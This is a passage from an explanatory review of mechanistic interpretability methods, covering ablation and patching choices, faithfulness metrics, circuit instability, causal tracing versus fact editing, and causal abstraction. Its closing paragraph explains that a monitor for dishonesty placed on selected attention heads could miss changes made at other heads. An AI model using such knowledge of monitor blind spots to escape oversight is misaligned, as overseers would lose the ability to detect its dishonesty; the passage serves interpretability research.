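Integrated Gradients did worse than the first-order estimate even with the right baseline. It changed all the connections together along its path, while the experiments changed one at a time. A more elaborate method can therefore be less accurate if it describes a different intervention from the one tested.

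Dhawan found a related problem in the choice of average. Replacing a current with its average on the same video leaves some information about that video in the network. With this replacement, a search found sets of connections that seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. These sets had a median of only 4.5 connections, and just three of them contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output.

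### Is the result stable across prompts, metrics and samples?

The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects the INT and, as Zhang and Nanda found, the peak in causal tracing. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that a whole circuit's faithfulness score also changes with the ablation method and can exceed 100%. This could happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

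Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They swapped some components or connections in published circuits for others, then compared pairs of the resulting circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness as the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. They counted a circuit as better if, with everything outside it resampled, it more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts (for greater-than, a correct answer). The table shows how often the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness.

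| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing a description of code | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation on the greater-than task, the score ranked the better of two circuits higher no more often than chance. When it ranked the worse circuit higher, that circuit gave correct answers 25.5 percentage points less often than the better one, on average. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the altered signals that the circuit receives from outside. As evidence, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals, and the ranking reversed in 96 of them.

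The comparison favours resample ablation because resampling also determines which circuit counts as better. The high error rates for the other two ablations therefore show mainly that the ablations disagree, not that resampling is right. The errors in the first column are harder to dismiss because both measurements use the same type of ablation. They presumably reflect sampling noise and the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers.

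In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and found that it varied greatly between prompts of the same kind. They then repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the dataset with replacement). They also paraphrased the prompts and changed the noise strength, the averaging method and the attribution method. Across three tasks and three models, gradient approximations added further variation, and almost every change produced substantially different circuits.

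The Jaccard similarity of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 have a similarity of 80/120, or 0.67.

An average can be reliable even when responses vary widely between prompts. The PIEs of most heads in the IOI circuit vary widely, but with 1,000 pairs of prompts, the standard error of each mean is about a thirtieth of the standard deviation. Circuits are more fragile because a search has to include or exclude each connection. A tiny change in the scores can swap two connections on either side of the cut-off, so low similarity between circuits may come from many borderline choices.

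### What test models and benchmarks can validate

One way to check a method is to run it on a network whose mechanism is known. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of small test models with known circuits, and its repository includes 129 Tracr programs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of those programs, the INT was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching a component can interact with the rest of the network only if some operation combines its output with another variable that the new input also changes, for example by comparing two counts.

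Noising and denoising give the same results in Tracr models, but in GPT-2 medium the rank correlation between the two on IOI was only 0.15. Recovering a Tracr program shows that a method can trace simple connections, but does not test whether it can handle backups, copy suppression or components that matter only in combination.

Ranking circuits by faithfulness is harder in test models produced by training. In ten such models from InterpBench, Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 1% to 16% of pairs with resample ablation and 8% to 70% with zero ablation. In one of the ten, it never ranked another circuit above the known one but still misranked some of the alternatives against each other.

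Dhawan's approach avoids artificial models by measuring the effect of each individual connection in a trained model. It provides a reliable reference for scores assigned to individual components, but not for circuits. When adding connection classes in order of their true individual effects, Dhawan needed a median of 320 of the 604 to reproduce the fly model's behaviour in most of the test videos.

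The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods on trained language models. Its circuit tests measure faithfulness, so they can show that one method's circuits preserve the output better than another's under a given ablation. These tests have the problems that Geng and colleagues describe, and they can't show whether a circuit includes the backups.

MIB also compares methods for locating variables. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, most of these tests count how often an intervention produces the answer that a hypothesis predicts, and some also require other attributes to stay unchanged. A high score is good evidence that the intervention controls the variable, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses that site or direction, because the excess effect that training can create also counts toward accuracy. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's maps, DAS was significantly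 more accurate than patching the whole state at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where its effect was inflated. Where both methods get every answer right, accuracy can't reveal any inflation.

### A checklist for reporting responses

1. State the prompts, the replacement values, the output measure and what the network recomputes. For matched inputs, also give the dose.
2. Compare the altered activations with natural ones at the same site, and test whether the difference between them changes the response in other contexts.
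3. Repeat the main result with a second type of replacement. Report both noising and denoising, with the INT.
4. If training chose the intervention, name the loss and report the effect of patching the whole state at the same site.
5. Repeat the intervention with attention frozen to see how much of the effect depends on changed attention weights.
6. Check attribution scores against exact interventions of the same kind, including a random sample of low-scoring components. A high reliability score, in Zhang and Wang's sense, marks estimates that curvature could reverse.
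7. Ablate the selected components together and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects.
8. Redraw the prompts many times, and report intervals for the effects and the similarity of the resulting circuits.

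## What a response shows about a component's role

Even a carefully measured response shows only that changing a component changes something else. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this causal relevance and distinguishes it from causal role, which is what the component computes.

Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a song region of the brain disrupts a bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to a song region, the singing is impaired only temporarily. They explain that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region does. Ablating a component resembles sudden silencing because the network has no chance to retrain without the component. Ablation can overstate the component's role, as silencing did in the birds, or understate it when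 backup components compensate.

To test a component's role, a researcher has to state the operation it is thought to perform and derive which later quantities should change, in what direction, and which should stay the same. For example, ablating either S-inhibition head 8.6 or name mover 9.9 lowers the logit difference on IOI, which shows only that both heads are relevant. If 8.6 redirects the name movers' attention, ablating it should make them attend more to "John", but they should still copy whichever name they attend to. If 8.6 instead writes the answer itself, ablating it should hardly change their attention.

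### Redundant causes and broken chains

Most interventions test whether the output would have changed if a component had been different. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two ways this test can mislead.

In overdetermination, several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. Removing one rock at a time reveals no cause, because the other rock still breaks the bottle. The smooth OR function has the same structure. Backup heads are instead an example of what philosophers call preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Conditional co-ablation can find such backups once the first cause is known, but with simultaneous causes there may be no known component to start from.

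Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar functions usually add to each other's effects, so each still has a measurable effect on its own. The two overlapping MLP layers on the greater-than task are an example.

The other problem is that causal dependence is not transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

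The same can happen in a network. Suppose component a writes 1 towards the wrong answer, and a later component b reads a and writes the same amount towards the right answer. The logit difference is y = 3 − a + b, with b = a = 1 in the normal run.

| Intervention | Value of b | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Ablate b | 0 | 2 |
| Ablate a and let b recompute | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 3 |
| Remove a only from what b reads | 0 | 2 |

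Here b depends on a, and y depends on b, but y does not depend on a. Joint ablation can solve overdetermination if the researcher includes all the redundant components, but it doesn't help here because ablating both components leaves y at 3. Path patching and recording b itself both reveal the chain. Mueller therefore recommends reading each edge in a circuit as a claim about the two components it connects, not about the output.

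A chain from a through b to the output is guaranteed to be transitive under certain conditions. In one version, every route from a to the output must pass through b, and a must be able to produce every value that b can take. Mueller suggests that the whole residual stream could serve as b. But a single neuron can't produce every value the stream can take, so the second condition would still fail.

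An explanation that includes only components with an effect on the output can therefore leave out how the model computes its intermediate steps. For example, a published circuit for how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next number, but no inputs to that feature. When Mueller measured the feature's activation instead of the output, he found earlier features for individual numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. He also found features for citations that contain numbers, but keeping every local dependency like this soon makes a graph too large to interpret.

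### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where a model stores a fact is a good place to change it. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, then restores activations and measures how far the right answer comes back. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, they recorded the tracing effect around each MLP layer. They then used ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, to insert a false answer by changing the weights of one MLP layer at a time, for nine layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved.

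The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also ran tests with more room for improvement, combining four editing methods with five goals, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite the noise that tracing adds. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

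They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during a run, but an edit at another layer can override that information. They still consider tracing informative because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Another explanation, from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), is that causal tracing and attribution patching favour components that extract a fact for the output over those that look it up, which makes the resulting edits less robust. Tracing may also be too unstable to predict much about a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. This is only one fact, but instability this large would weaken any correlation between tracing results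 and editing success.

Tracing results averaged over many facts agree better with where edits work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. In both kinds, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The layers where edits worked best overlapped with these but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring editing success directly.

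*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that layers chosen by tracing did better than the last three layers on four of five measures, though three of the four gains were below half a point. The last layers are a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did in the last layers of GPT-J.

The reverse inference, that a behaviour is located where an edit succeeds, is also weak. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied the 16 attention heads in Alpaca-7B whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a simple truthfulness vector at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference, which could be taken as evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness, often disappeared when Wang and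 Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five where a trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. A successful edit therefore shows only that a location is one of possibly many that can control the behaviour.

### Testing a stated algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter test because the researcher must first write down an algorithm and use it to predict the results of interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁), whether the second pair matches (Y₂), and whether Y₁ and Y₂ are the same.

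An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm to a separate part of the network. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is "false".
2. Choose a source input, such as square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, where Y₂ is true.
3. In the algorithm, replace the base input's Y₂ with the source's. Both variables are now true, so the predicted answer is "true".
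4. In the network, copy the activations assigned to Y₂ from the source run into the base run, and check whether the answer is also "true".

This is activation patching with an exact prediction for every pair of inputs, including pairs where the output should stay the same. The proportion of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. The researcher can also replace Y₁ and Y₂ together, using two different sources. Three shapes give 81 inputs and therefore 81³ = 531,441 such tests. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm and confirmed that it passed all of them. In trained networks, where a variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers usually search for an alignment with DAS, by learning a rotation of the activations.

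### When several explanations pass

More than one algorithm can get a perfect score on the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on every input, with an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms by causal abstraction and found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

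The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, but the reduction levelled off after about four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it constrains an explanation far less than ordinary text would. A language model also uses the same components for many tasks, which may rule out more alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could shrink in real models, but say this would have to be shown.

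The result also depends on which alignments the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each layer's state identifies the input uniquely and that each layer has, for every possible answer, a state that produces it. A complex enough map can then carry out the algorithm itself, by recovering the input from the state and returning a state that produces the predicted answer.

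This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a nonlinear map to reach 100% accuracy on IOI in randomly initialized Pythia models, which cannot perform the task. A rotation came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410M model. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test much more informative. This restriction has some support because, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly.

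But linear maps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose that a coordinate u separates two kinds of input, and that moving the state along another coordinate, v, changes the answer. In the network, u has no influence on v. A linear map can define new coordinates

z₁ = u and z₂ = v − ku

for any number k. Copying z₁ from the source run while keeping z₂ from the base run changes v by k(u_source − u_base). The intervention therefore uses u to control the answer through v, a connection that exists only in the map.

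They found such a feature in Llama-3.1-8B. A benchmark had included the hypothesis that models adding two-digit numbers use a variable for whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and gives 91, so copying the variable's value from a sum without a carry should change the answer to 81. They could not find this variable with a rotation alone, but they could with a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. In those coordinates, one direction separated sums with and without a carry, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them, although self-repair may have hidden part of the loss.

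The same kind of map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B continued with a singular or plural verb, though a competent model of English should not use gender this way. Trying a deliberately implausible algorithm like this one, or a network with random weights, shows how easily a given class of maps can pass the test.

### Practical limits

A large model has too many combinations of components to test them all. Mueller suggests using greedy searches, which add one component at a time, and varying the interventions, for example by activating a component on inputs where it is normally inactive as well as ablating it where it is active. Both require less computation than testing every combination, but a greedy search can still miss a pair of components that only have an effect together.

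The field's reliance on IOI in GPT-2 small is another weakness. Researchers have checked interaction signs, response curves and searches for backups against the same 26 heads, so a mistake in that circuit could affect several of these conclusions. Many studies use larger models, but the mechanisms in those models are rarely known well enough to check the results.

The choice of components limits what an experiment can find. Hu and colleagues recommend treating this choice as a hypothesis and checking whether a larger or smaller unit explains the behaviour better. They cite evidence that a circuit's overall algorithm can stay much the same during training and across model sizes while the heads that carry it out change. They also cite evidence that two sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can learn different features that span a similar subspace. In such cases, a claim about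 one head or feature may be true of a single model or autoencoder but miss what stays stable across them.

Most experiments measure the answer at a single token. Park and Jo found that 98% of the new answers for 20,877 facts in CounterFact, the standard editing benchmark, were one token long in the vocabulary of one of their diffusion models. Edits worked well for these answers in both kinds of model, but got much worse in the diffusion models as answers became longer. Wang and Veitch found that the heads they had selected for truthfulness were slightly better than random heads at shifting the probabilities of fixed answers, but no better at making the model's own answers truthful.

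### When a partial explanation is enough

Many uses of interpretability don't require a unique or complete explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that one can judge an explanation by whether it predicts and controls behaviour, without settling whether it is the only correct one. If suppressing a feature stops a model from making a certain error on new inputs, the fix is useful even if other features would have worked too. Someone who wants to steer a model towards truthful answers could use any of the five heads that Wang and Veitch found. ROME is useful in the same way, since it edits facts reliably even at layers where tracing finds little.

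This standard still requires evidence that the predictions hold in the conditions where people will rely on them. Mueller recommends testing explanations on data that differs in controlled ways from the data used to find them. Knowing which components affect the output may be enough to edit or prune a model. Predicting how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs also requires knowing some of the intermediate steps, because they determine when the components become active.

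Monitoring a model for signs of dishonesty is harder than steering it, because a monitor works only if the behaviour depends on the monitored location, whereas steering needs just one location that works. Wang and Veitch's results show that changing an unrelated head can alter how truthful the answers are, so a monitor on the selected heads could miss the change.
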